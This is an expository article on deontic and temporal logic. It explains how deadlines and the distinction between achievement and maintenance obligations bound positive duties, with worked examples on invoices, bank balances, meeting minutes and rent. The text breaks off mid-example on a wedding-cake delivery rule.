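# Deadlines and the difference between achievement and maintenance obligations as bounds on positive duties

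## Positive duties, deadlines and two kinds of obligation

A positive duty is a duty to bring about or preserve something, rather than to refrain from something. Paying a bill is a positive duty, and so is keeping a bank account in credit while fees and standing orders drain it every month. Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with obligation, permission and prohibition, classes these duties differently. Paying the bill is an achievement obligation, which a single payment settles. Keeping the account in credit is a maintenance obligation, because the account must stay in credit every day for as long as the duty lasts, so no single deposit settles it. Logicians and computer scientists use this distinction when they check contracts, business procedures or software agents against a set of rules.

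Both duties are limited in ordinary life. The debtor owes a fixed sum by a due date, and the account only has to stay above zero. Without such limits, either duty can become an open-ended optimization target, an aim for which more effort always counts as better, so the agent never has reason to stop. If the duty is to "pay the creditor as much as possible", no sum is enough, and if it is to "make the account as safe as possible from overdraft", another deposit would always make the account safer.

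Software engineers separate open-ended goals from goals to achieve or maintain something. Van Lamsweerde's *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, a survey of how designers specify what a system is for, distinguishes "achieve" goals, which require a property to hold in some future state, from "maintain" goals, which require it to hold in every future state unless some other property holds. A third type, "optimize" goals, only compares behaviours and favours those that do better by a target with no clear-cut test of satisfaction. A stock example in the AI safety literature, given in the Alignment Forum entry *task goal*, is "make as many paperclips as possible". This goal covers every paperclip anywhere in space and future time, so an agent that holds it prefers more effort to less, up to the most it can exert.

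### The parts of an obligation

*Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) defines achievement and maintenance obligations using the same three conditions: a requirement that has to hold, a trigger that brings the obligation into force, and a deadline that ends the period. The paper tests an obligation against a trace, a finite list of states that records what is true after each step of a business procedure.

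- The trace satisfies an achievement obligation if, after every state in which the trigger holds, the requirement comes true at least once before the deadline has gone by. The trigger state itself may supply it.
- The trace satisfies a maintenance obligation if, after every state in which the trigger holds, a deadline state arrives and the requirement holds in every state from the trigger up to it.

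The period covered by either kind of obligation includes the deadline itself, so a payment on the due date is punctual and an overdraft on the last day is a breach. For an achievement obligation, the deadline is the date or event by which the agent must have acted, while for a maintenance obligation it is the point after which the agent may stop maintaining the required state.

Some systems count the deadline from the trigger. In *A Real-Time Semantics for Norms with Deadlines*, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk (2013) deal only with achievement obligations and write a norm as a triggering condition, a result and a time limit for achieving it. A rule that a seller owes the buyer a receipt within a day of payment becomes (buyer has paid, receipt sent, 1). They also list the ways an obligation can end, or be "discharged". The agent may fulfil it, the deadline may pass (although some duties outlive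 a missed deadline), or another norm may cancel it, as when the obligation to prepare a lecture in time cancels the obligation to finish a paper.

A maintenance obligation is not necessarily a positive duty. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (2014) notes that a maintenance obligation often implements a prohibition. In the bank account example, "keep the account in credit" and "never overdraw the account" describe the same histories. Whether the owner has to act depends on what else affects the balance. If it falls by itself, the owner has to make deposits to keep it above zero, but if nothing drains the account, the owner can comply by doing nothing.

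### Eventually, always and until

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, treats a history as an endless sequence of moments and adds a few operators to ordinary logic. "Eventually paid" means that payment happens now or later. "Always in credit" means that the account is in credit now and at every later moment. "In credit until paid" means that payment happens at some moment and that the account is in credit at every moment before it. A weaker "until" is also satisfied if payment never happens, provided the account stays in credit forever.

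In symbols, with the truth conditions that Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, sets out for them:

- Fφ ("eventually φ") is true at moment i if φ is true at some moment k ≥ i.
- Gφ ("always φ") is true at moment i if φ is true at every moment k ≥ i.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at moment i if ψ is true at some moment k ≥ i and φ is true at every moment j with i ≤ j < k.
- φ W ψ ("weak until") is true if φ U ψ is true or Gφ is true.

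Each of the first two can be defined using the other, since Gφ is the same as ¬F¬φ. For example, an account is always in credit just when it is not eventually out of credit.

Governatori suggests that F naturally expresses an achievement obligation and G a maintenance obligation, or U if the maintenance obligation covers only an interval.

This example follows a new bank account for six days. The invoice arrives on day 2 and is due on day 5. The owner pays it on day 4, which overdraws the account, and makes a deposit on day 5. The account closes on day 6. The last three rows show the verdict an observer could reach by the end of each day on each formula, evaluated from day 1.

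| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | account opens | invoice arrives | none | payment | deposit; due date | account closes |
| In credit | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| F paid | ? | ? | ? | true | true | true |
| G in credit | ? | ? | ? | false | false | false |
| in credit U paid | ? | ? | ? | true | true | true |

The question marks follow a rule that Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) analyse in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*. After a given stretch of history, a formula counts as true if every endless continuation would make it true, false if every one would make it false, and undecided otherwise. Bollig (2026) proves in *Runtime Verification* that a true or false verdict reached this way is permanent, so the deposit on day 5 does not change the verdict on "always in credit".

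The invoice triggers the obligation to pay, and the due date is its deadline. The owner meets this obligation with a day to spare, since payment would still have been on time on day 5 and late only from day 6. On day 4, the owner fails to meet the obligation to keep the account in credit from opening to closing.

A third obligation is to keep the account in credit from the arrival of the invoice until the payment. The formula with U is true, because U requires credit only at the moments before the payment. The definition of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues includes the closing state, when the account is not in credit, so by their test the owner is in breach. The result depends on whether the period includes its last moment, which "until" in plain English does not specify.

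A duty also survives its own violation, unlike a formula: a debtor who has not paid was still under an obligation to pay. If G(in credit) stands for the obligation to keep an account in credit, an overdraft contradicts it, and a rule that begins "if the account must always be in credit and it is not" has a condition that can never be true. Governatori uses this point to argue against temporal logic as a language for law. He wrote a short fictional privacy act, translated it into temporal formulas, and found that a course of action satisfied them even though about a dozen legal professionals agreed it was illegal. He concedes that this defeats only this translation, not every possible one. It is safer to read a formula as describing the histories in which someone has complied, and as leaving open what the duty is and what follows a breach.

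### Why an undated duty to achieve something escapes violation

Hindriks and van Riemsdijk begin with the example of a rule that a seller must give a buyer a receipt if the buyer pays for a product. The rule sets no deadline. Whether the buyer complains after an hour, a week or a year, the seller can answer that she will do it later without contradicting the rule. Nobody can ever point to a violation, so she has little reason to act.

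Temporal logic makes the argument exact by separating safety properties from liveness properties, a distinction that goes back to Leslie Lamport's informal contrast between "something bad does not happen" and "something good eventually happens". In the definitions that Amjad and colleagues use, whenever a safety property fails, some finite stretch of history is enough to show that it has failed. No finite stretch can show that a liveness property has failed, because every stretch has some continuation that satisfies the property. "The seller eventually hands over the receipt" is a liveness property because any finite record without a receipt can be continued with one in which the seller hands it over.

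Violation is still possible in principle. If the seller never hands over the receipt in an endless future, the formula is false of that future, but no one can ever observe the violation.

The seller can prove compliance for a single sale with one receipt, but no finite record can settle the shop's general rule, "whenever a buyer pays, a receipt eventually follows", or G(pays → F receipt). Whatever the record so far, the rule is false if buyers keep paying forever without another receipt, and true if receipts come at every moment from now on. Amjad and colleagues use a formula of the same shape, with requests and acknowledgements, to show that some properties never get a verdict.

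Adding a deadline to a duty changes the class of property it expresses. "A receipt follows within one day" fails as soon as a day has passed without a receipt, and the record of that day is enough to prove the failure. Henzinger (1992) makes the general point in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that an eventual response is a classical liveness property, while a response within a certain amount of time has many characteristics of safety. This is because time passes whether or not the agent acts.

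That last assumption must be stated because a formal model can violate it. Suppose a model's steps fall 12, 18 and 21 hours after the sale, and so on, each halving what is left of the day. The model has infinitely many moments but never reaches the deadline. Hindriks and van Riemsdijk exclude such cases by requiring that time eventually passes every point. They can then prove that an obligation nobody ever fulfils ends in a violation, as long as no other norm cancels it and nobody postpones the deadline endlessly.

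An event is a less reliable deadline than a date. "Before the buyer leaves the store" works only if the buyer leaves. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) deals with this by defining an agent as obliged to do one thing before another only if the second thing will eventually happen. This keeps the logic coherent, but somebody has to know that the event will happen before they can say that the duty exists, which isn't a problem with a calendar date.

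The argument about undated duties is limited because it assumes that any continuation is possible. Bollig treats the more general case, in which an observer knows something about how the system behaves. In one example, a system sooner or later enters one of two modes, only one of which comes with an error. Once the observer sees the other mode, they can permanently rule out "an error eventually occurs" without needing a date. Likewise, anyone who knows that the seller has died and the shop has closed can conclude that no receipt will come. As long as the agent can still perform an undated duty, an observer cannot rule out that they will, and this is when a deadline would be most useful.

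People often supply the missing date without noticing. According to *From Liveness to Promptness*, designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some bound that we have not worked out", although the formula sets no bound on the wait. Some systems deliberately allow obligations without deadlines. Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, model a client's obligation to repay a bank loan as a liveness property, but concede that a real-time deadline, such as the end of the current month, would often be more natural. *Modeling and Managing Temporal Obligations in GUCON Using SPARQL-star and RDF-star* (2025) describes a rule system in which a doctor must sign a patient's diagnosis report within 12 hours of the end of the hospital stay. An obligation in this system may lack a start time or a deadline, but not both. If an obligation to achieve something has a start time but no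 deadline, it is in the same position as the seller's receipt.

### Why an undated duty to maintain something never ends

The duty to keep a bank account in credit works the opposite way. "Always in credit" is a safety property, so a single overdraft on any day conclusively breaches the duty. No number of days in credit completes it, because the owner could still overdraw the next day, and the verdict remains "undecided" even after thirty years without an overdraft. An undated duty to maintain therefore binds the agent every day, whereas an undated duty to achieve lets the agent keep postponing the act.

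An end date solves this problem, just as a due date solves the other. If the duty covers six days, an owner who stays in credit on all six has fulfilled it at the end of day 6 and can prove it.

| Obligation | Can a finite record prove compliance? | Can a finite record prove a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement, no deadline | yes, at the first success | no, while success remains possible |
| Achievement, with a date | yes, at the first success | yes, once the date has passed |
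| Maintenance, no end date | no, while a lapse remains possible | yes, at the first lapse |
| Maintenance, with an end date | yes, at the end date | yes, at the first lapse |

A duty that ends with an event can combine two demands. With the strong "until", "in credit until paid" requires the account to stay in credit up to the payment, which is a safety property, and requires the payment to happen, which is a liveness property. Amjad and colleagues re-prove Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider's classic theorem that every property of this kind splits into a safety part and a liveness part. When the agent doesn't control the closing event, the weak "until" is the fairer reading, but an agent whose closing event never comes then stays on duty forever.

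Colombo Tosatto and colleagues avoid both difficulties by stipulating that the last state of every trace counts as a deadline, whatever else is true in it, and by allowing "global" obligations, which have no trigger or deadline of their own and run for the whole trace. This is reasonable for the procedures they study, which contain no loops and always end, because the end of the procedure can also be the end of the duty. But an agent that runs indefinitely has no last state to serve as a deadline.

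These results also show that whether a duty is positive is a separate question from whether a finite record can refute it. Méry and Merz treat prohibitions as safety properties and obligations as liveness properties, which suits duties to refrain and duties to achieve. It does not suit a duty to keep a draining account in credit, which requires action but has the logical form of a prohibition.

### Bounds on time, on result and on effort

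A duty can be limited in time, result or effort. A deadline limits time by settling when the duty is over. A limit on result sets how much of an outcome is enough, and a limit on effort sets how much work the agent may put in. This classification is a working tool for comparing cases and does not come from the logical literature. Its nearest precedent is the entry *task goal*, which defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Duties of payment and upkeep have no obvious region of space, so the classification uses a limit on the outcome instead.

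A positive duty can have a bound on time, result or effort without having the other two. "Raise as much money as possible by Friday" bounds only the time, and the deadline may well make the fundraiser work harder until then. "Raise 500 euros" bounds the result but sets no date, so the fundraiser may never start. "Spend one evening raising money" bounds the effort, and it is satisfied even if the evening brings in nothing.

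Compared with this list, the three-part obligation lacks a limit on how much the agent may spend. The deadline limits time, and the trigger only sets when the duty begins. The requirement limits the result only if it is a condition with a threshold, such as a balance above zero, rather than a quantity to maximize.

Writing a spending limit into the requirement does not provide the missing bound on effort. Under "Pay the bill, at a cost of no more than 50 euros in fees", a debtor who faces fees of 60 euros is in breach, although a bound on effort should release him. A second norm that cancels the duty once the cost reaches a certain level comes closer, but somebody has to write that norm and choose the level.

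The choice between achievement and maintenance also determines what happens when the agent reaches the required result. Under the rules of Hindriks and van Riemsdijk, an achievement obligation disappears in the state where its condition comes true, so the bound on result also ends the work, at least for an agent that can be sure it has succeeded. A maintenance obligation may have the same threshold, but it continues after the agent reaches it. The owner of the draining account has to find the fees again next month, so the total effort grows with the length of the period even though the required balance never rises. One can therefore ask whether a deadline, or a choice between the two kinds of obligation, bounds time, result or effort.

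## A logic for being obliged to act before a deadline

In 2004 the computer scientists Jan Broersen, Frank Dignum, Virginia Dignum and John-Jules Meyer defined an operator for achievement obligations with deadlines. They write it O(ρ ≤ δ), which means an agent is obliged to bring about the result ρ (rho) before the deadline δ (delta). The deadline can be a date or any other condition that becomes true at some moment, such as the opening of a meeting.

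This line of work began with software agents. Dignum and Kuiper's *Combining dynamic deontic logic and temporal logic for the specification of deadlines* (1997) describes an agent that continually checks an agenda to decide what to do next, and usually has to act before a certain deadline or as soon as possible. Broersen's *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL* (2006) gives a more basic reason for building a deadline into the operator. Nobody can be shown to have violated an undated duty like the seller's duty to hand over a receipt, and in Broersen's view an obligation that nobody can violate is no obligation. He considers the objection that a borrower can violate an undated duty to return a library book by burning it. He replies that this reading is contrived, because the duty would then only require the borrower not to destroy the book, and the borrower would never have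 to return it.

In the example used from here on, a club secretary has to send out the minutes before the next meeting opens. The result ρ is that she sends the minutes, and the deadline δ is that the meeting opens.

### A tree of futures and a mark for violations

Linear temporal logic evaluates a formula on one history, but an agent who still has a choice has several possible histories ahead. The 2004 operator therefore uses computation tree logic (CTL), in which time branches. Each moment has one or more possible next moments, and a future is any path forward along the branches. The letter E in front of a temporal formula means "in at least one future", and A means "in every future". So EF(sent) is true if the secretary sends the minutes in at least one future, and AF(sent) is true if she sends them in every future.

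CTL has no notion of duty, so the operator adds one with a violation constant, Viol, which is true whenever the agent is in breach. The idea comes from the logician Alan Ross Anderson. Lokhorst (2008), in *Anderson's Relevant Deontic and Eubouliatic Systems*, gives Anderson's 1967 definition, which adds a constant V, for "the violation" or "the bad thing", and defines "A is obligatory" as "if not A, then V". Anderson wanted the "if" to be relevant implication, which requires a real connection between the condition and its consequence. According to Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, later logicians often use necessary implication instead, so that A is obligatory if V is true in every possible case where A fails. In 1988 Meyer applied the idea to actions, defining an action as forbidden if performing it leads to a state where V is true.

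Anderson's reduction avoids the difficulty that Governatori raised about using temporal formulas to express law. It expresses the duty as "if the account is not in credit, there is a violation", which remains true when the account is overdrawn and implies that a violation has occurred.

The constant Viol does not specify the penalty for a breach. In the companion paper *Meeting the Deadline*, Dignum, Broersen and the same two colleagues leave sanctions to separate rules. Broersen's 2006 version replaces Viol with a stated penalty, such as being liable to a fine. If the penalty can never be true, the agent cannot break the norm, so it becomes a hard constraint on behaviour. If the penalty is always true, the norm is empty, because complying makes no difference.

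### The definition, tested on five futures

The definition of the 2004 operator is

O(ρ ≤ δ) = ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol))

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The part in the inner brackets describes a moment when the deadline arrives and there is no violation. The "until" formula adds that ρ has not happened by then. E means that some future goes this way, and the first negation sign negates that claim. The whole formula therefore means that there is no future in which the deadline arrives, the result has not come about, and the agent is not in violation.

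The "until" in these papers includes its final moment, unlike the U in the bank account example, so minutes sent just as the meeting opens are on time.

| Future | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Does it fit the excluded pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | minutes sent | meeting opens | nothing | no, the minutes went out in time |
| 2 | nothing | meeting opens, violation | nothing | no, there is a violation |
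| 3 | nothing | meeting opens, violation | minutes sent | no, there is a violation |
| 4 | nothing | secretary cancels the meeting | nothing | no, the deadline never arrives |
| 5 | nothing | meeting opens | nothing | yes |

Suppose that only futures 1 to 4 are possible on day 1. None of them fits the excluded pattern, so the secretary is obliged to send the minutes before the meeting. If future 5 is also possible, the formula is false, because she could let the meeting open without minutes and not be in breach. Futures 2 and 5 contain the same events and differ only in the violation, so whether she has the duty depends entirely on where the violations occur.

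The operator bounds the duty by requiring only one occurrence of ρ. The secretary has to send the minutes only once, on any day up to the meeting. The operator does not limit the effort required. If the printer breaks and she has to copy the minutes by hand, the formula stays the same. Putting the job off does not end the duty early, because if O(ρ ≤ δ) is true now, it stays true until either ρ or δ happens.

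"Before" sometimes requires more than a single occurrence. Ju and Grilletti (2017), in *A Dynamic Approach to Temporal Normative Logic*, discuss the command to ensure that a table is clean before a meeting, and count it as fulfilled if the table is clean just before the meeting starts. O(ρ ≤ δ) would be fulfilled even if the table was clean on Monday but filthy again by the meeting on Wednesday. The operator suits results that last, or acts that only have to happen once, such as sending a letter.

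### What follows from a deadline obligation

Anyone obliged to achieve a result before a deadline is also obliged to achieve any logically weaker result before that deadline. If the secretary must send the minutes and the accounts together before the meeting, she must send the minutes before the meeting. The same rule produces Ross's paradox, an old puzzle of deontic logic. If she must post a letter by Friday, it follows that she must post it or burn it by Friday. Burning the letter satisfies the weaker obligation but not the original one, so the inference is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the weaker duty for the whole duty.

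Making the deadline more specific also preserves the obligation. If the minutes must go out before a meeting opens, they must go out before a meeting opens with the auditor present, since every meeting with the auditor is a meeting. The inference holds because the formula covers every arrival of δ while ρ has not happened, so it also requires a violation at a second meeting without minutes. Broersen's 2006 version covers only the first arrival of δ, and he lists the inference as invalid. Suppose that no minutes go out and the auditor misses the first meeting but comes to the second. His version requires a violation only at the first meeting, so there may be none at the second, which is the first with the auditor present.

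Two obligations with the same deadline do not combine into one obligation to achieve both results at once. Suppose a secretary has one duty to be at the bank before a meeting and another to be at the printer's before the same meeting. She can go to one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The rule logicians call agglomeration would combine these duties and require her to be in both places at the same time, so the logic rejects it.

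The designers also took the operator to be transitive: if ρ must precede δ and δ must precede γ (gamma), then ρ must precede γ. Transitivity does not follow from the definition. Suppose the secretary must send the minutes before the meeting opens, and must open the meeting before the year ends. In one future she opens the meeting without having sent the minutes, and is in violation at that moment. The year then ends with no violation, although she never sends the minutes.

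- O(minutes ≤ meeting) is true, because there is a violation when the meeting opens.
- O(meeting ≤ year's end) is true, because the meeting came first.
- O(minutes ≤ year's end) is false, because the year ends without minutes and without a violation.

The inference becomes valid if violations are permanent, because the violation from the meeting then still exists when the year ends. Ju and Grilletti's models include this rule, so every state that follows a bad state is also bad. Broersen's 2006 paper lists transitivity as invalid for his basic operator.

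### Deadlines that the agent can prevent

Future 4 in the table satisfies the formula because the meeting never opens. If δ never arrives in any future, O(ρ ≤ δ) is true for every ρ, and nobody can violate it. Dignum and colleagues describe such an obligation as valid but void. They also consider two alternatives, which are to say that an obligation with an impossible deadline cannot exist, or to treat the deadline as badly chosen and still require the agent to produce the result eventually.

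A secretary who also calls the meetings can therefore comply by never calling one. Whether this is a loophole depends on the duty. Broersen's example is the Dutch traffic rule that drivers must indicate before they turn off. A driver who goes straight on complies with the rule and isn't evading it. But if the members need the minutes in any case, the secretary defeats the purpose of the duty by never calling a meeting.

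Broersen separates the two cases by what the agent controls. He uses alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends CTL with formulas about what an agent or group can ensure whatever everyone else does. He calls O(ρ ≤ δ) alone a "temporal order obligation". It becomes a real deadline obligation if the agent has no strategy for keeping δ from ever happening. Being unable to bring δ about is not enough, since someone who cannot cause a meeting may still be able to block it. His formula for a proper deadline requires δ to come true after exactly n steps in every future and at no other time, which holds for a calendar date but not for most events.

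The operator lets an agent comply by preventing the deadline δ. This allows her to evade some achievement obligations, but it makes the operator useful for maintenance obligations, which are normally fulfilled in this way. Broersen defines the obligation to maintain φ until ψ as the obligation to achieve ψ before φ fails, or O(ψ ≤ ¬φ). On this definition, an account holder who must stay in credit until an invoice is paid must pay the invoice before the account goes out of credit. The deadline here is an overdraft, and she can comply by making sure it never happens, as a duty to stay in credit requires.

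Broersen's definition also applies to the account holder whose payment on day 4 overdrew the account. The payment and the overdraft fall on the same day, and Broersen counts a result as on time if it coincides with δ. The account holder would therefore have met the obligation under his definition, but is in breach under the test of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues.

### Results that were coming anyway

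Suppose that the secretary eats breakfast before the meeting in every possible future. Then no future contains a meeting without an earlier breakfast, so O(breakfast ≤ meeting) is true. She is obliged to eat breakfast, although no rule requires it. Dignum and colleagues trace the problem to a missing causal link. The definition ensures that a violation occurs if the agent fails to act in time, but not that it occurs only if she fails.

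The single violation constant can also make too much obligatory. If the secretary is certain to be in violation when the meeting opens, perhaps because she has spent the club's money, then no future contains a meeting without a violation. The logic therefore counts everything as obligatory before the meeting, including singing the national anthem.

Broersen proposes two additions. "Ought implies can" requires that the agent can achieve ρ before δ. "Ought implies can avoid" requires that she can also fail to comply, and he calls an obligation with this second condition "deliberate". Breakfast no longer counts as obligatory, because the secretary has no future in which she skips it. This excludes duties that make no difference to what the agent decides, which is reasonable for a planning agent. It is less natural as an account of law, where a person who would never consider stealing still has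 a duty not to steal.

Broersen states that transitivity does hold for deliberate obligations, but a variant of the earlier counterexample refutes this claim too. He applies transitivity to a puzzle by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, in which a man ought to help his neighbours and, if he helps, ought first to tell them that he is coming. Suppose the man can either help without telling them, and incur a penalty when he helps, or not help at all, and incur one when it becomes too late. Both obligations are deliberate, since he can break either. But if he helps unannounced, the moment when it becomes too late can pass without a penalty, so it does not follow that he must tell them before then. Broersen's treatment of the puzzle still works, because its last premise, that the man will not help, rules this future out.

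### Results that someone else produces

Dignum and colleagues give the example of an author who is obliged to write the introduction to a paper but doesn't. A co-author gets tired of waiting and writes it. The introduction exists before the deadline, so the formula with a plain ρ is satisfied. But if the obligation was personal, the author has not fulfilled it.

They deal with this by adding an agency operator. E<sub>a</sub>ρ means that agent a sees to it that ρ, and this E is unrelated to the E that means "in some future". An obligation of agent a then requires E<sub>a</sub>ρ before the deadline rather than just ρ. Acting takes one time step in their logic, so if a sees to ρ now, ρ is true at the next moment. An agent whose deadline is already here is therefore in violation, even if ρ is true, because there is no time left to act.

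Not every positive duty is personal in this way. Ju and Grilletti point out that someone commanded to ensure that the table is clean may get another person to clean it. The debtor in the earlier examples can usually do the same, since a creditor rarely minds if a relative pays the bill. An agency operator can also make a duty more demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* distinguishes "Jane ought not to light the candle" from "Jane ought to bring it about that the candle is not lit". On most accounts, the second also requires her to stop other people from lighting it, for example by locking it in a box.

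### A causal definition and what it costs

*Meeting the Deadline* revises the operator to make the link between failure and violation work in both directions. In the revised definition, agent a is obliged to achieve ρ before δ if every future meets these conditions:

- The deadline arrives at some point, and the agent is not in violation at any moment before it.
- If the agent sees to ρ before the deadline, there is no violation from then on.
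- If the agent does not see to ρ before the deadline, there is a violation at the deadline and at every later moment.

The revised definition solves the problem of the secretary who has spent the club's money. She is in violation at the meeting even if she sings the anthem first, so singing it is no longer obligatory. The definition only partly solves the breakfast problem. If she sees to her breakfast in every future, the meeting is certain to open, and there are no violations anywhere, then all three conditions hold and breakfast is still obligatory. To rule out this case, the definition needs Broersen's condition that the agent can do otherwise.

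Requiring the deadline to arrive removes void obligations, but an agent who controls the deadline can still escape a duty. Under the revised operator, the secretary has no obligation to send the minutes if she cancels the meeting in even one possible future, whereas under the simple operator she had to actually cancel it to escape the obligation.

An obligation to achieve a result no longer implies an obligation to achieve a weaker one. Suppose again that the secretary must send both the minutes and the accounts. If she sends only the minutes, she is in violation from the meeting onward. But an obligation to send the minutes would require no violation in this future, since she sent them. These two statements contradict each other, so the duty to send both documents does not imply a duty to send one.

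The most serious problem comes from giving each agent only one violation constant. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* notes that the revised definition cannot handle rent, because an agent who has paid once can never be in violation again. A missed deadline creates an equally serious problem, because the agent is then in violation forever, while any new obligation requires a period without violation before its deadline. A tenant who misses May's rent could therefore never be obliged to pay later rent.

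Dignum and colleagues recognise that violations need to refer to particular obligations, and consider giving each obligation its own label. This would separate May's rent from June's, but it would also hide real conflicts. Someone may be obliged to pay a conference fee and then, after a budget cut, be forbidden to pay for any conference. If the two norms have unrelated violation labels, the logic no longer shows that they clash.

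### After a missed deadline

Only some duties still serve a purpose after their deadline. Dignum and colleagues contrast a conference paper, which is useless if it arrives late, with a traffic fine due by the end of the month, which the driver still owes after that date.

Their two papers differ on what happens to the simple operator at this point. In the 2004 account, the obligation lasts until the result or the deadline arrives, whichever comes first. In *Meeting the Deadline*, the simple operator persists after the deadline. The formula supports the second description, but persistence has little effect if the deadline is a date. If the driver has not paid by 31 January 2026, the formula is still true on 1 February, but only in the void sense, because that date will never come again and no further delay can violate it. If the deadline is a recurring event, such as a club meeting, each new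 meeting without the minutes brings another violation. The obligation ends at the first deadline only in Broersen's 2006 version, which ignores every later arrival of δ.

Under the causal definition, the obligation always ends at the deadline and only the violation remains. This suits the conference paper but not the fine, because the driver would then gain nothing by paying late. Dignum and colleagues concede that people can normally make up for a violation, and suggest that a violation could instead trigger a new obligation. Meyer describes another refinement, based on how an action changes the agent's status. An action that takes the agent out of a state of violation is a "deontic improvement", and paying a fine late could count as one.

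Broersen and Brunel (2008), in *'What I Fail to Do Today, I Have to Do Tomorrow'*, look for a combination of temporal and deontic logic whose main requirement is that an unfulfilled obligation about the future carries over to the next moment. Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap (2026), in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus*, use a logic of actions and their effects, in which an obligation continues until something explicitly stops it. In their example, an agent who unlocks a door becomes obliged to get it locked again. This obligation has no deadline, so it has the same weakness as the seller's undated duty to hand over a receipt.

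### Violations tied to a norm, an agent and a time

*Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022), co-authored by Frank Dignum, replaces the violation constant with a record for each violation, giving the norm violated, the agent who violated it, when the obligation began and when the breach occurred. It records breaches by acting separately from breaches by failing to act. Violations are still permanent, but their dates distinguish new ones from old ones, so a tenant who missed the rent in May can still fulfil or violate the obligation for June.

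The framework also records whether the agent has repaired a violation or been punished for it, so one norm can take effect when another is violated. In the paper's example, anyone who drops litter in a plaza has a second obligation to pick it up before leaving, and has to pay a fine if they don't. The fine for littering is a contrary-to-duty obligation. The single constant could represent it only poorly, because it could not show which breach the fine was for.

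The obligation operator in this framework still requires the deadline to arrive in every future, so an agent who can prevent the deadline has no obligation. It also allows only one deadline per norm at a time, so a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until they have paid May's or May's deadline has passed. An obligation to do two things still does not imply an obligation to do either. The paper attributes this to the way it marks an action or omission as the cause of a violation, and says that a logic with a more direct account of actions and their consequences might do better.

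Other researchers have put time into the logic's language instead of using abstract deadline conditions. In *Specifying Deadlines with Continuous Time Using Deontic and Temporal Logic* (1998), Dignum and Kuiper found that definitions designed for discrete time fail when time is continuous, and built a new framework for that case. In *Timed Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2021), Kharraz, Leucker and Schneider attach time intervals to norms and add a "reparation" operator for what an agent must do after a breach.

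Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, combine an obligation operator for each agent with an operator for seeing to it that something happens. They express a fixed deadline by counting steps into the future. For a promise with no date, their formula means that at some future moment the agent will be obliged to act at that moment. The person who made the promise may therefore have no duty to act today, and a creditor cannot name a day by which the duty must have begun.

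## The invoice, the bank balance and the wedding cake

An operator such as O(ρ ≤ δ) treats every missed deadline alike. But an unpaid invoice, like the traffic fine, remains due after its deadline, while a late wedding cake is as useless as a late conference paper. *Characterising Deadlines in Temporal Modal Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) therefore replaces the single operator with a small set of rules for each duty. The rules specify when the duty begins and ends, what counts as a violation and, for some duties, what follows from one.

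### Rules that allow exceptions

The rules belong to defeasible logic, in which later information can overturn a conclusion. A defeasible rule supports its conclusion unless there is evidence to the contrary, as in "a customer who receives an invoice has to pay it". A defeater can block a conclusion but cannot establish the opposite. For example, "if the goods may be faulty, the customer might not have to pay" blocks the conclusion that the customer must pay, but does not prove that she is free not to.

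Rules can also outrank each other, as when a later clause of a contract overrides an earlier one. A conclusion stands if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule against it is overridden by a stronger one. Governatori and colleagues chose this logic because it separates exceptions from violations. For example, withholding payment falls under an exception if the goods are faulty but is a violation if they are sound.

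Every statement in the logic carries a time or an interval. Time is a finite list of moments, which are days here, so a duty that runs "indefinitely" runs to the last day on the list. In the rules below, ⇒ marks a defeasible rule and ⇝ marks a defeater.

### The invoice

A customer must pay within 30 days of receiving an invoice. This is an achievement obligation with three rules:

- Initiation: the invoice arrives on day t ⇒ the customer is obliged to pay from day t onwards, indefinitely.
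- Termination: the customer is obliged to pay on day t and pays on day t ⇝ she is not obliged to pay on day t + 1.
- Violation: the invoice arrived on day t and the customer is still obliged to pay on day t + 31 ⇒ there is a violation on day t + 31.

Suppose the invoice arrives on day 0 and the customer pays on day 20. Her duty begins on day 0 and the defeater ends it on day 21, so she has no duty left to violate on day 31. If she never pays, the duty is still in force on day 31, and the violation rule applies.

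As printed, the termination rule blocks the duty only on day 21, and the initiation rule still supports the duty from day 22. Applied literally, the rules would put a customer who paid on day 20 in violation on day 31. *On the Representation of Deadlines in a Rental Agreement* (Governatori, Hulstijn and colleagues, 2007) gives a version that avoids this, because its defeater blocks the duty permanently from the day after payment.

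The 30 days only determine when someone checks whether the customer has paid, and are not part of the initiation rule. The deadline therefore bounds how long she can wait without a breach, and only payment ends the duty.

### The bank balance

A customer must keep a positive balance for 30 days after opening an account. This maintenance obligation needs only two rules:

- Initiation: the account opens on day t ⇒ the customer is obliged to have a positive balance from day t to day t + 30.
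- Violation: the customer is obliged to have a positive balance on day t and does not have one ⇒ there is a violation on day t.

No termination rule is necessary, because the customer cannot complete the duty early. The initiation rule includes the end date, and the duty ends on that date whether or not she has complied.

Suppose she opens the account on day 0 and has a shortfall from day 20 to day 30. The violation rule applies on each of those days, so she commits eleven violations. If the shortfall continues on day 31, it no longer counts as a violation.

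The daily count gives her a reason to repair the balance quickly. The test of Colombo Tosatto and colleagues has a single result for the whole period, so a customer who is overdrawn on day 20 has already failed and loses nothing more by staying overdrawn until day 30. Under the 2007 rules, the duty remains in force after each violation until the period ends, and a deposit on day 21 would have prevented ten of the eleven violations.

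### The wedding cake

A baker must deliver a cake before the wedding party. This is another achievement obligation, but one that lapses at its deadline:

- Initiation: the couple order the cake on day t, and the wedding is on day w ⇒ the baker is obliged to deliver from day t to day w.
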